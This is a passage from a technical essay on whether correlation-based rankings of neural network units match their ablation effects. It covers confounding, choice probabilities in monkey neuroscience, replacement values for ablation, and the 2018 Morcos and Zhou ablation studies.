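Another standard way to deal with a common cause is to compare only cases in which it is the same. Here the common cause is the image, which determines the unit's activation. Holding the image fixed would remove all the confounding, but the activation would then have a single value and couldn't correlate with anything.

Causal inference from observations requires positivity, which means that each value of the supposed cause must have some chance of occurring at each value of the confounder. The full image determines a neuron's activation, so every other activation value has a probability of 0 and the requirement fails. An observational method therefore has to hold less than the whole image fixed and assume that this is enough to control for confounding.

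Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps*, hold the correct label fixed. They deal with features of the input, such as colour, and not with units. Their example is a classifier that separates red circles from green squares by shape alone. Colour correlates perfectly with its output although the classifier never uses it. To find out whether a predictor uses a feature X, they test whether X and the prediction P are independent among inputs with the same ground truth GT:

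X ⊥ P | GT

If X and P remain dependent, they conclude that the predictor uses X.

They applied the test to 8 × 8 grids of random numbers. One hidden quantity, α, set the spread of the numbers in each grid, and another set their average. The task was to recover α, and the two candidate features were the grid's mean and standard deviation. At a significance level of 0.01, the test indicated that a small convolutional network used the standard deviation (p = 0.009) and not the mean (p = 0.46). It also indicated that a linear estimator, which cannot compute a standard deviation, used the mean and not the standard deviation.

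The case closest to an idle unit was an "oracle" that returned the true α without using the grid. A grid's standard deviation closely follows α, so it was highly statistically dependent on the oracle's output, but the test correctly classified it as unused. This case was easier than it looks because the oracle's output is α, so when α is fixed the output doesn't vary and no feature can correlate with it.

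For units in a real classifier, holding the label fixed leaves much more of the common cause uncontrolled. Two photographs labelled "bedroom" can show beds of different sizes, and bed size affects several bed units and the logit together. Reimers and colleagues explicitly assume that the ground truth is the only confounder in how the data arise. Casacuberta and colleagues rank channels on photographs of one class, which also holds the label fixed and depends on the same assumption.

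The test also assumes faithfulness, meaning that two variables are independent only if the causal structure makes them so. Reimers and colleagues note that effects that cancel out violate this assumption. The output o = A − 0.9B is an example. If A and B are normally distributed, B and the output are independent, and the test would classify B as unused even though changing B has a large effect on the output.

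In *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-18 image classifier that predicts from drone photographs whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. They tested eight features on 194 images. Because no test of conditional independence is reliable for every kind of data, they used three. They concluded that the classifier used the image's brightness, its recording date and the diameter of the cauliflower's head, but not the plant's position in the field or the amount of weed around it.

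The head diameter isn't visible in the photographs because leaves cover the head. Penzel and colleagues infer that the network builds an internal estimate of the diameter from what is visible. They may be right, but the test would give the same result if the classifier used some visible property of the leaves that varies with head size among plants of the same label. The recording date isn't visible either, so information about it must reach the network through something like the light or the growth of the plant. Penzel and colleagues say that their plots of prediction against feature value do not show what would happen if someone changed the feature.

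Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, try to adjust for a confounder when identifying which parts of a language model are responsible for toxic answers. Political conversations, for example, attract more toxic language than others, so a component that responds to politics would seem responsible for toxic answers even if it had no effect on them.

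Their data come from two models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, completing prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's completions and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The researchers sorted the prompts into three clusters to represent topics, then weighted the prompts so that prompt and topic were uncorrelated, keeping the weights as even as possible. They used the weighted data to estimate how much of the prompts' effect on toxicity passed through each multilayer perceptron, the fully connected block in each layer.

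After the adjustment for topic, a few blocks accounted for less of the effect and the contributions were more even, especially in Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues therefore concluded that toxicity was less localized than it had seemed. We would expect this pattern from the covariance formula if part of some blocks' scores came from topic.

The evidence is preliminary. Each block has 1,536 or 3,072 dimensions, so the result doesn't show which individual neurons matter. Three clusters are a coarse measure of topic, and the rate of toxic answers differed between them by only about two percentage points in Bloomz and one in Phi-3-mini. Fotouhi and colleagues also recognize the positivity problem, since a prompt determines the activations. They compress the prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each, which makes different prompts more likely to produce similar activations but also discards information.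 They had not yet tested whether switching off the blocks they identified reduces toxicity, which they name as future work.

### Neurons that predict a monkey's choice

Neuroscientists faced the same problem decades before anyone ranked the units of an image classifier. In a typical experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and reports their direction by looking left or right. The researchers show the same stimulus many times and record whether a neuron fires more on trials that end in one choice than on trials that end in the other. They then calculate the neuron's choice probability, which is the probability that it fired more on a random trial ending in its preferred choice than on a random trial ending in the other. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's firing has no relation to the choice.

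A neuron can have a high choice probability because it influences the choice or because it fluctuates together with neurons that do. Ralf Haefner and three colleagues worked out how the two combine in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability* (2013). Haefner (2015), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities*, restates the result and extends it to animals that favour one answer. When the two choices are equally common, it is

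CPᵢ ≈ ½ + (√2/π) × (Cw)ᵢ / √(Cᵢᵢ wᵀCw)

where w holds the weights with which the brain reads out the neurons and C holds the covariances of their noise. The fraction is the correlation between the neuron and the weighted sum that decides the choice, and its numerator, (Cw)ᵢ, is the covariance formula for an image classifier in matrix notation.

Haefner also considers a large pool of equally weighted neurons and neurons outside it with zero weight. If c is the average correlation within the pool and d is the average correlation between an outside neuron and the pool, the fraction is √c inside the pool and d/√c outside it. When d equals c, the zero-weight neurons have the same choice probability as those in the pool. If c is 0.1, both fractions are 0.32, which agrees with the example of the 512 units. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*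 credits Cohen and Newsome (2009) with observing that neurons uninvolved in a decision can acquire choice probabilities through correlation alone.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared this kind of correlation with the effect of silencing neurons. In monkeys, they recorded from the brain's middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to motion, and its lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where neurons gradually raise or lower their firing as the evidence comes in. This gradual change had led many researchers to think that LIP accumulates the evidence for the decision. The average choice probability was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, which by Haefner's formula correspond to correlations of about 0.09 and 0.44 with the quantity that decides the choice.

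The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into one area at a time. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP, the area with the much stronger correlation, reduced it by only 3.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The drug had worked in LIP. Electrodes showed that the neurons had fallen silent, and in a separate task the monkeys chose targets on the affected side less often.

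A second pair of areas shows the same pattern. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues analyse experiments in which monkeys judged the direction of their own movement. Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) predicted the monkeys' choices considerably better than neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), but only silencing MSTd made the judgements worse. They found that two opposite explanations fitted both kinds of data, one in which the brain gives VIP too much weight and one in which it gives VIP too little. Which is right depends on how the noise in the two areas is correlated, which nobody had measured. In the formula, w cannot be worked out from the correlations without C.

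The analogy with an image classifier has limits. A monkey's neurons vary even when the stimulus stays the same, so neuroscientists can hold the image fixed and still correlate a neuron's activity with the monkey's decisions. This is impossible in an ordinary classifier, whose units always respond the same way to the same image. Brains also have feedback connections, and Katz and colleagues suggest that the signals in LIP may be a consequence of the decision. In a feedforward network, a unit's activity cannot be a consequence of the output.

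LIP's role is also disputed. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had, in four monkeys, and analyzed the first 100 trials separately. In those trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. The bias faded and was nearly gone by the 500th trial, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. An average over whole sessions could easily miss this effect. Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of compensation and found none, but Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections left many relevant neurons active.

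When Jeurissen and colleagues silenced LIP, the monkeys' preference between the two targets shifted, but their sensitivity did not change consistently, so the results do not establish that LIP accumulates the evidence. They do show why a failed inactivation is weak evidence that an area plays no part, which the paper summarizes as "causation does not imply necessity". A trained classifier's weights stay fixed during a test, so it cannot relearn its task, but other units may already carry the same evidence as the silenced unit.

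## How to test a unit by ablation

Ablation does to one unit of a classifier what muscimol did to a whole area of a monkey's brain, except that the experimenter can silence exactly one unit and switch it back on afterwards. To check a correlation ranking this way, the experimenter has to

1. pick a layer and list all its units, including those with low correlations;
2. choose the value that will replace a unit's activation;
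3. choose a set of images that the network did not train on;
4. choose the outcome to measure, such as a logit or the accuracy on one class;
5. run the images through the untouched network, recording every unit's activation and the outcome;
6. overwrite one unit on every image, rerun the later layers, record how much the outcome changes, and restore the unit;
7. repeat step 6 for each unit, rank the units by the size of the change, and compare this ranking with the correlation ranking.

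Testing only the top-ranked units takes less compute and would reveal any that have no effect. But it would miss units with a low correlation and a large effect, such as the suppressor B in o = A − 0.9B.

Testing all 4,224 channels of VGG-16 on 10,000 images takes about 42 million runs. A graphics card that processes 2,000 images per second can do this in just under six hours, or test a single layer of 512 channels in about 43 minutes. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, tested every channel of a VGG-16 this way on nearly 6,000 photographs of birds.

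Researchers silence a unit either by overwriting its activation, as Morcos and colleagues did, or by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero, as Zhou and colleagues did. In a plain network the two methods give the same result, but batch normalization can make them differ. Normalization subtracts a stored mean after the convolution and adds a learned constant, so a filter whose weights are all zero can still output a nonzero number at every position. Overwriting the activation at the end of the layer avoids this. Researchers can check their code by overwriting a unit with its own activation, which should leave every output unchanged.

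### What to put in the unit's place

Setting a unit to zero assumes that zero means "nothing detected". This assumption is often reasonable for a channel that outputs zero whenever its pattern is absent, but not for one whose activation stays between 8 and 12 on every image.

Replacing a unit's activation with its mean assumes that the mean is neutral. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, fix a filter to its mean output because this blocks the information passing through it while preserving the average signal from the layer. They call this "zeroing out", which could be mistaken for setting the filter to zero. For a channel, the mean can be one number for the whole grid or a separate number for each position. Separate means preserve spatial patterns, such as a sky unit's higher activation near the top of the picture.

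A third method, resample ablation, replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen image. The unit does produce this value on some image, but the value may indicate something absent from the image being tested, as when a bed unit's activation on a bedroom is used while the network processes a picture of a beach. The result also depends on which image is drawn, so it needs averaging over several draws.

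When the output is a weighted sum, we can calculate how these choices differ. Suppose a unit has a positive weight w, and its activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The table gives the average change in the output and the typical size of the change (the square root of the average squared change).

| Replacement | Average change | Typical size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −wμ | w√(μ² + σ²) |
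| Mean | 0 | wσ |
| Value from another image | 0 | √2 × wσ |

Correlation would rank units by wσ if the units in the layer did not covary. Replacing a unit with its mean measures exactly wσ, so in the linear case any disagreement between the two rankings comes from covariance with other units or from sampling error. The effect of zero ablation also depends on the unit's mean μ, which correlation ignores. In the earlier example, setting the unit that never varies to zero lowers the output by 10, while replacing it with its mean changes nothing.

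*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, draws the same distinction between zero ablation, which removes both a component's average and its variation, and mean ablation, which removes only the variation. Which one to use depends on the question. A unit that adds the same amount on every image can't explain why the network labels one photograph a bedroom and another a youth hostel, although setting it to zero could change many labels.

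A unit can have a large effect on individual images even when the table shows an average change of 0. Replacing a last-layer unit with its mean lowers the logit on images where the unit was above its mean and raises it on the others, so the signed changes cancel. To measure the size of the effect, the experimenter has to average the absolute or squared changes.

### Zero, the mean or an optimized constant

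In an appendix, Morcos and colleagues silenced more and more channels in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting them either to zero or to their mean at each position. Setting them to zero did significantly less damage, so they used zero in all their other ablation experiments. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) predicts the opposite, as do the linear formulas, in which the term for zero, √(μ² + σ²), is never smaller than the term for the mean, σ.

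A likely explanation is that many channels are silent on most images. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest, so that its mean is 1. Setting it to zero changes its activation on only 10% of images, with an average absolute change of 1 across all images, while setting it to its mean changes its activation on every image, with an average of 1.8. The average squared change, however, is slightly smaller for the mean (9) than for zero (10). Which replacement does more damage therefore depends on whether many small changes or a few large ones disturb the later layers more. When many channels are ablated together, the small changes can add up on every image. The appendix compares the two values only for channels ablated cumulatively, so the result may not hold when units are ablated one at a time.

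Some later pruning methods use the mean instead. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) deletes neurons whose activations vary little and adds their mean contribution to the next layer's bias. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that the mean is the best constant replacement under certain conditions, including that the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's activation averages to zero over the images.

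Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose searching for the best constant directly. They argue that replacing an activation can do damage in two ways. It deletes information that the network was using, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion reflects the importance of the component, so they choose the constant a* that does the least damage overall:

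a* = argminₐ E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the network's original output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component set to a, and L is the loss between the two. The value a* is found by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the constant a*. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from individual constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the least harmful one. Since a* also carries no information about the input, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from another replacement to spoofing.

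They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model, with sentences that it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, the loss from zero ablation was about nine times the loss from the optimal constant, compared with nearly six times for a value from another input (resampling) and three times for the mean. They then compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero, 0.83 for both the mean and resampling, and 0.91 for the optimal constant.

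These components were attention heads and entire multilayer perceptrons. Zero is not a natural resting value for their outputs, so it may be a worse choice for them than for a channel that is usually inactive. In an image classifier, one could approximate the method by trying a dozen constants across the channel's range, picking the least damaging one on half of the images, and measuring its effect on the other half.

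Researchers still disagree about which value to use, at least for language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary but uses it in the main experiments, then repeats them with the mean. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) uses zero because results with the mean varied more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well single ablations identify backup components in GPT-2-small. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.60 with zero, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with the mean.

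When checking a correlation ranking, replacing a unit's activation with its mean is the better main test because correlation also ignores the unit's average. Repeating the test with zero as the replacement doubles the computation, but it shows which units matter mostly through their average activation.

### Choosing the images and the outcome

A network is often extremely confident about its training images. The average training loss of Molchanov and colleagues' bird classifier was only 0.00461, although it misclassified more than a quarter of the test photographs. This confidence may change the size of the units' measured ablation effects more than their order. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.957 between ablation results from training and test images. The correlation and ablation rankings should use the same mix of images, because a unit's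 correlation with the output across 365 scene types isn't directly comparable with the effect of ablating it on bedrooms alone.

The logit of the predicted class is a sensitive outcome, but if an ablation adds the same amount to every logit, this logit changes while all the probabilities stay the same. Measuring the gap between the top two logits avoids this problem.

The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. It can change even when no predicted label does, and a few images can dominate the average. A drop in p from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the loss by about 0.1, while a drop from 0.10 to 0.01 raises it by 2.3. Li and Janson measure loss against the network's original output instead of the correct label.

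Accuracy is easier to interpret but coarser, and many units may tie because removing them changes nothing. Class accuracy has a further problem if the experimenter keeps only the largest drop across all classes, as Zhou and colleagues do for one of their measures, because chance alone can make that drop large. ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 classes with 50 images each, so each image counts for two percentage points of its class's accuracy. Suppose that removing a unit turns an average of one image per class from right to wrong, and one from wrong to right, at random. Overall accuracy stays about the same, but the largest class drop will typically be about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues also plot each unit's largest gain in class accuracy, which helps to judge whether its largest drop is more than noise.

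Ablating a unit can also improve accuracy on a particular class. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small fully connected network to recognize handwritten digits. Removing one of its units lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%.

The experimenter therefore has to decide whether to keep the sign of the change in loss. If removing three units changes the loss by +5, +1 and −4, a signed ranking puts the third unit last and an absolute ranking puts it second. Molchanov and colleagues tried both rankings when deleting channels from their bird classifier, removing the lowest-ranked channels first. The absolute ranking preserved accuracy better, even though the signed ranking first deletes channels whose removal lowers the loss. They attribute the signed ranking's worse result to instability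 that builds up when many deletions each cause a large change.

The result also depends on whether the experimenter takes the absolute value before or after averaging over images. If removing a unit raises a logit by 2 on half the images and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average change is 0 and the average absolute change is 2. The experimenter should compare a ranking by |r| with absolute effects. The experimenter can also check the sign of r. If r is positive and that sign is right, the logit should fall on the images where the replacement lowered the unit's activation.

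### Units to compare with

The effect of an ablation means little without a comparison. Ghorbani and Zou split ImageNet's validation images into two halves of 25,000, one for validation and one for testing. When they removed the 20 filters that their method ranked highest from Inception-v3, a large convolutional network, its test accuracy fell from 74% to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change it.

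Beating randomly chosen units is weak evidence for a score, because a score can do so just by favouring highly active units or influential layers. In Molchanov and colleagues' VGG-16, a channel's mean activation had an average within-layer rank correlation of 0.56 with the effect of removing it. Removing a typical channel also had less effect in deeper layers, and Morcos and colleagues likewise found that ablations did more damage in early layers than in later ones.

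For a fairer control, the experimenter matches each top-ranked unit with several units from the same layer that have a similar mean activation but a low correlation with the output. If removing these units has as much effect as removing the top-ranked ones, the correlation adds no information beyond layer and activation. The link with activation varies in strength between networks. It was only 0.09 for AlexNet on ImageNet, so matching on activation would have made less difference there.

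### Scoring the agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of unit i, and N is the number of units, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

ρ is 1 when the two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When units tie, as they often do if the outcome is accuracy, the experimenter gives them their average rank and applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. For unrelated rankings, ρ has a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.04 for 512 units and 0.45 for six.

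The calculation should stay within one layer, because a pooled ranking mixes differences between units with differences between layers. In Molchanov and colleagues' VGG-16, the correlation for mean activation fell from 0.56 to 0.35 when they pooled all the layers, but rose to 0.64 when they rescaled the scores within each layer before pooling.

People who use a correlation ranking usually look only at its top few units, so they also need the top-k overlap, which is the number of units in both top-k lists divided by k. The top 20 lists of two unrelated rankings of 512 units share 0.8 units on average, and they share four or more less than 1% of the time.

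The numbers for these six units are invented to show how a unit's correlation with the output can differ from its ablation effect. The effect is the average absolute change in a logit when the experimenter replaces the unit's activation with its mean.

| Unit | Correlation with logit | Rank | Effect | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0.79 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
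| C | 0.61 | 3 | 2.4 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0.55 | 4 | 1.9 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 0.20 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 0.08 | 6 | 0.0 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/210 = 0.54. In a full layer, that would look like respectable agreement, close to the 0.56 for mean activation. But the two rankings have no top-two unit in common. The two units with the highest correlations have a combined effect of 0.5, compared with 4.3 for C and D. Two units picked at random would average 1.6.

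In a larger layer, the same error barely lowers ρ. If the top four of 512 units had these ranks and the other 508 were in the right order, ρ would be above 0.999999. The weakness of the top-k overlap is that it depends on k. In the table, it is 0 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 4. Reporting the overlap for several values of k, along with the combined effect of the chosen units, shows this dependence.

Sampling noise also limits how closely the correlation and effect rankings can agree. Repeating each ranking on a second set of images shows how reproducible it is. If the correlation ranking correlates with its repeat at 0.6 and the effect ranking with its repeat at 0.9, the two measured rankings would correlate at only about √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73, even if the underlying rankings matched perfectly.

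### Reading the disagreements

A useful plot puts each unit's |r| on the horizontal axis and its effect on the vertical axis. A unit at the lower right has a high correlation and little effect. It may be idle, like the snow unit with a weight of zero, or redundant, meaning that other units supply the same evidence when it is silent. Removing one unit at a time can't distinguish these explanations.

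A unit at the upper left has a large effect despite its low correlation with the output. If replacing its activation with zero has a large effect but replacing it with the mean has almost none, the unit contributes mainly through its constant level. If both replacements have a large effect, the unit may be a suppressor, or it may raise the output on some images and lower it on others. If the effect is large with some replacement values but small with the best constant, this suggests that the replacement itself is causing much of the damage, perhaps by creating an internal state that no image would produce.

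This plot doesn't show other failures. The experimenter can detect a correlation with the wrong sign only by comparing signed values. If agreement is good across the whole network but poor within each layer, the correlation ranking identifies influential layers but not the influential units in them.

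## What removing single units showed in image classifiers

In 2018, two groups of researchers removed units from image classifiers one at a time and compared the damage with scores calculated from the units' activations. Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance. Zhou and colleagues tested both selectivity and the activation–output correlation, and concluded that they are good predictors of a unit's importance to individual classes. The two groups disagreed mostly because they measured damage differently.

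### Selectivity and the damage to the whole network

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: a fully connected one that reads handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network has 2,816 channels across all its layers, including 64 in the first and 512 in each of the last three. For each unit, they calculated its selectivity on the test images, then set the unit to zero and recorded the effect on the test loss.

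In the digit network, the Spearman correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had very little effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. In ResNet-50, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others.

Suppose a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it follow a joint normal distribution. For two units picked at random, removing the more selective one would then do more damage about 53% of the time at a correlation of 0.095 and about 35% of the time at −0.428.

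The CIFAR-10 figure could be misleading because it pools all the layers. Morcos and colleagues also found that selectivity rises with depth and that ablations do more damage in early layers. These two trends alone would produce a negative correlation. As an extreme case, suppose a network has two equally large layers, and every early unit is less selective than every late unit and does more damage when removed. The pooled Spearman correlation would be −0.75 even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer.

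Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately and found that most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, while the later layers showed no relationship. The result for later layers matters more in practice because people usually look there for units that detect a class.

The negative relationship within early layers may arise because class selectivity doesn't depend on how large a unit's activations are. Multiplying them all by ten leaves the index unchanged. A channel that responds weakly, and only to a few images of one class, can therefore have a high index even though setting it to zero changes almost nothing. The correlation between a unit's activation and the output doesn't depend on the activation's scale either.

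Mutual information also predicted damage poorly, although the results were less consistent. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was somewhat related to damage in the very early and very late layers.

Finally, Morcos and colleagues compared each channel's selectivity with the L1 norm of its filter, the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights. Earlier work on pruning had found that this norm predicts the damage from removing a filter. They reasoned that if selectivity also predicted damage, the two scores should correlate. The scores were uncorrelated in ResNet-50 and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network.

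This argument is weaker than the direct test. Two scores can each correlate at 0.6 with the damage without correlating with each other, if they capture different reasons why a unit matters. The norm is also hard to interpret in these networks because they use batch normalization, which cancels the effect of doubling all of a filter's weights.

Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may even harm a network. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested this by rewarding or penalizing selectivity during training. Penalizing it raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 network on Tiny ImageNet by over 2%, and rewarding it lowered accuracy in every network tested. A network can therefore do well without highly selective units if it is trained that way, but an ordinary network may still depend on the ones it has.

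Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that their 2018 experiments also support no conclusions about units that detect a feature shared by many classes. A wheel detector would respond to cars, trucks and bicycles, so its class selectivity could be low even if it detected wheels reliably.

### Correlation and the most damaged class

Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing the correlation ranking, because one of their scores is a unit's largest correlation with the network's probability for any class. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Then they removed units one at a time and recorded the overall drop in accuracy and the largest drop on a single class.

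As noted earlier, removing the bed unit in AlexNet barely changed overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also hurt accuracy on fountains and hot springs. In the version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background made the network worse at recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

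Removing a single unit never lowered the Places network's overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half the units in its last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, but chance is unlikely to explain drops this large. Each class has 200 test photographs. If removing a unit randomly switched an average of 4 photographs per class from right to wrong and another 4 from wrong to right, the largest drop in any class would typically be about 4 percentage points. For the largest drop to reach 10 points by chance, the removal would have to switch an average of about 23 photographs per class each way.

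Zhou and colleagues then compared the scores of all the units in the Places version of AlexNet with the damage caused by removing each one. Their charts show a drop in accuracy as a negative number, so a negative correlation between a score and the largest class drop means that removing higher-scoring units does more damage to the worst-affected class. A positive correlation with the overall drop means that removing those units does less damage to overall accuracy.

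The largest class drop correlated negatively with selectivity and the activation–output correlation, and these relationships were particularly strong. It also correlated negatively, but more weakly, with concept alignment, a third score that measures how well the regions where a unit is active overlap with labelled objects or textures. The overall drop correlated positively with all three scores. Removing units that correlated strongly with some class probability therefore tended to do more damage to a single class and less to the network as a whole.

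Barrett and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the first selectivity study, put the correlation between selectivity and the largest class drop at about −0.22 and call it relatively weak. At that strength, the more selective of two units would cause the larger drop about 57% of the time. They also report that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, but many were unimportant.

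The comparison also covers the whole network at once, so differences between layers may account for part of both results.

More recent evidence that removing units can harm performance on a single class comes from removing several at once. Chouman and colleagues silenced the eight filters that their selectivity score ranked highest for each class in a CIFAR-10 classifier. Performance on images of that class that the network had classified correctly fell by 38.3 points, compared with 3.6 points when they silenced eight random filters. This supports using selectivity to choose a group of filters, but some of the eight may have contributed nothing to the drop.

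### Guessing which class will suffer

A unit's highest correlation and its largest class drop can belong to different classes. For example, a unit might correlate most with "ski resort", while removing it does the most damage to "bedroom". It would still count as a success in the comparison of maximum values if both numbers were large.

Zhou and colleagues therefore tested whether a unit's correlations predict which class its removal damages most. They trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starting weights and used the units of the last convolutional layer. They fed each unit's correlations with all 365 class probabilities into a logistic regression. They trained the regression on three of the networks and used it to predict the most damaged class for each unit in the other two.

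The regression was right for 196 of the 512 units (38.28%) in the two test networks, since AlexNet has 256 channels in that layer. Uniform guessing would get one or two right.

A fairer baseline would always guess the class that was most often the most damaged in the training networks. If youth hostels were the most damaged class for one unit in ten, always answering "youth hostel" would be right about 10% of the time. Zhou and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it's unclear how much the correlations add, although a single class would have to be the most damaged for more than a third of units to account for the 38%.

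Some of the 316 wrong answers may have been near misses. For the bed unit, "bedroom" would count as wrong because removing the unit hurt the youth hostel class more. But anyone who took the predicted class as fact would be misled about most of the units.

The other scores did almost as well as the correlation. Concept alignment was right for 198 units, selectivity for 195, and an average of all three predictions for 200. The standard error of each percentage is about two points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The three scores seem to contain much the same information about which class a unit affects.

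The regression was also trained on the ablation results of 768 units in the first three networks, about two units per class, so it could correct for classes that are easily damaged. A practitioner with only the correlations couldn't make that correction and would have to pick the class with the highest correlation. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often that works.

### Removing random directions

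Ranking units makes sense only if single units are meaningful parts of the network. A layer could instead encode information in arbitrary combinations of units, with no single unit more specialized than any random combination.

Zhou and colleagues checked this with a random rotation. At each position of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the activations form a list h of 256 numbers. A rotation turns it into 256 new numbers, each a weighted sum of the old ones. Rotating back recovers h exactly, so the network's accuracy doesn't change. To remove one random direction, the researchers set one of the new numbers to zero before rotating back. This replaces h with

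h − (q · h) q

where q is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1. If all the weight in q is on one unit, the formula sets that unit to zero and leaves the others alone. If q is random, it changes all 256 units, and each unit's squared weight averages 1/256.

Removing a real unit generally lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. The same was true in a late layer of ResNet-18. Removing real units also lowered overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny.

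Training had therefore concentrated some class-specific information in single units, and the large drops for individual classes are not just the effect of losing any one of 256 dimensions. However, the control does not test the correlation ranking, because it compares all the units with random directions without separating highly correlated units from the rest.

### Why both results can hold

Zhou and colleagues reconcile the two studies by pointing out that overall accuracy is an average over classes. In a hypothetical example, removing unit P lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on one class and has no effect on the others, while removing unit Q lowers it by 0.2 points on every class. If there are more than 100 classes, removing Q lowers overall accuracy more than removing P does, even though P matters far more to one class.

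| Unit | Largest class drop | Overall drop, 365 classes | Overall drop, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, serves one class | 20 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Q, serves every class | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With 365 classes, removing P does far more damage to a single class, while removing Q does more damage overall. P would probably have the higher selectivity and the higher correlation with a class probability. In a layer of such units, both scores would be positively related to the largest class drop and negatively related to overall damage, as Zhou and colleagues found.

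The last column shows a limit of this explanation. With only ten classes, P does ten times as much overall damage as Q, so selective units should do more overall damage if they matter much to their own class. Yet Morcos and colleagues found almost no relationship between selectivity and damage in the digit network and none in the later layers of the CIFAR-10 network, though both networks have ten classes. Averaging over classes can explain their ImageNet result much more easily.

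Batch normalization may account for part of the difference. The convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues used it, and the AlexNet in Zhou and colleagues' main comparison did not. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to AlexNet, removing a single unit did less damage to the class it affected most. Dropout, which randomly switched off half the channels of the last convolutional layer during training, reduced the damage much further in that layer but increased it in the layer before. The way a network is trained therefore partly determines how strongly a class depends on one unit.

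*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class-selective neurons appear in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and that removing them then harms the network more than removing them later. A selectivity ranking may therefore be much less useful on a finished network than on an early copy of it.

Neither 2018 study rules out confounding for an individual unit. Suppose that removing any one of 14 of the 20 most correlated channels in a layer lowers accuracy on some class by at least 10 points, while the other six duplicate the activity of useful channels but have no effect on the output. Correlation would look like a good predictor, because 14 out of 20 could be far better than chance, but the six channels with no effect would have equally high correlations.

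Neither study compared units with similar activations either, so part of the relationship across units may come simply from how active they are.

The 2017 correlation method makes claims about single predictions, and neither study tests those, because both measured loss or accuracy over many photographs.

### Which weights go with damage

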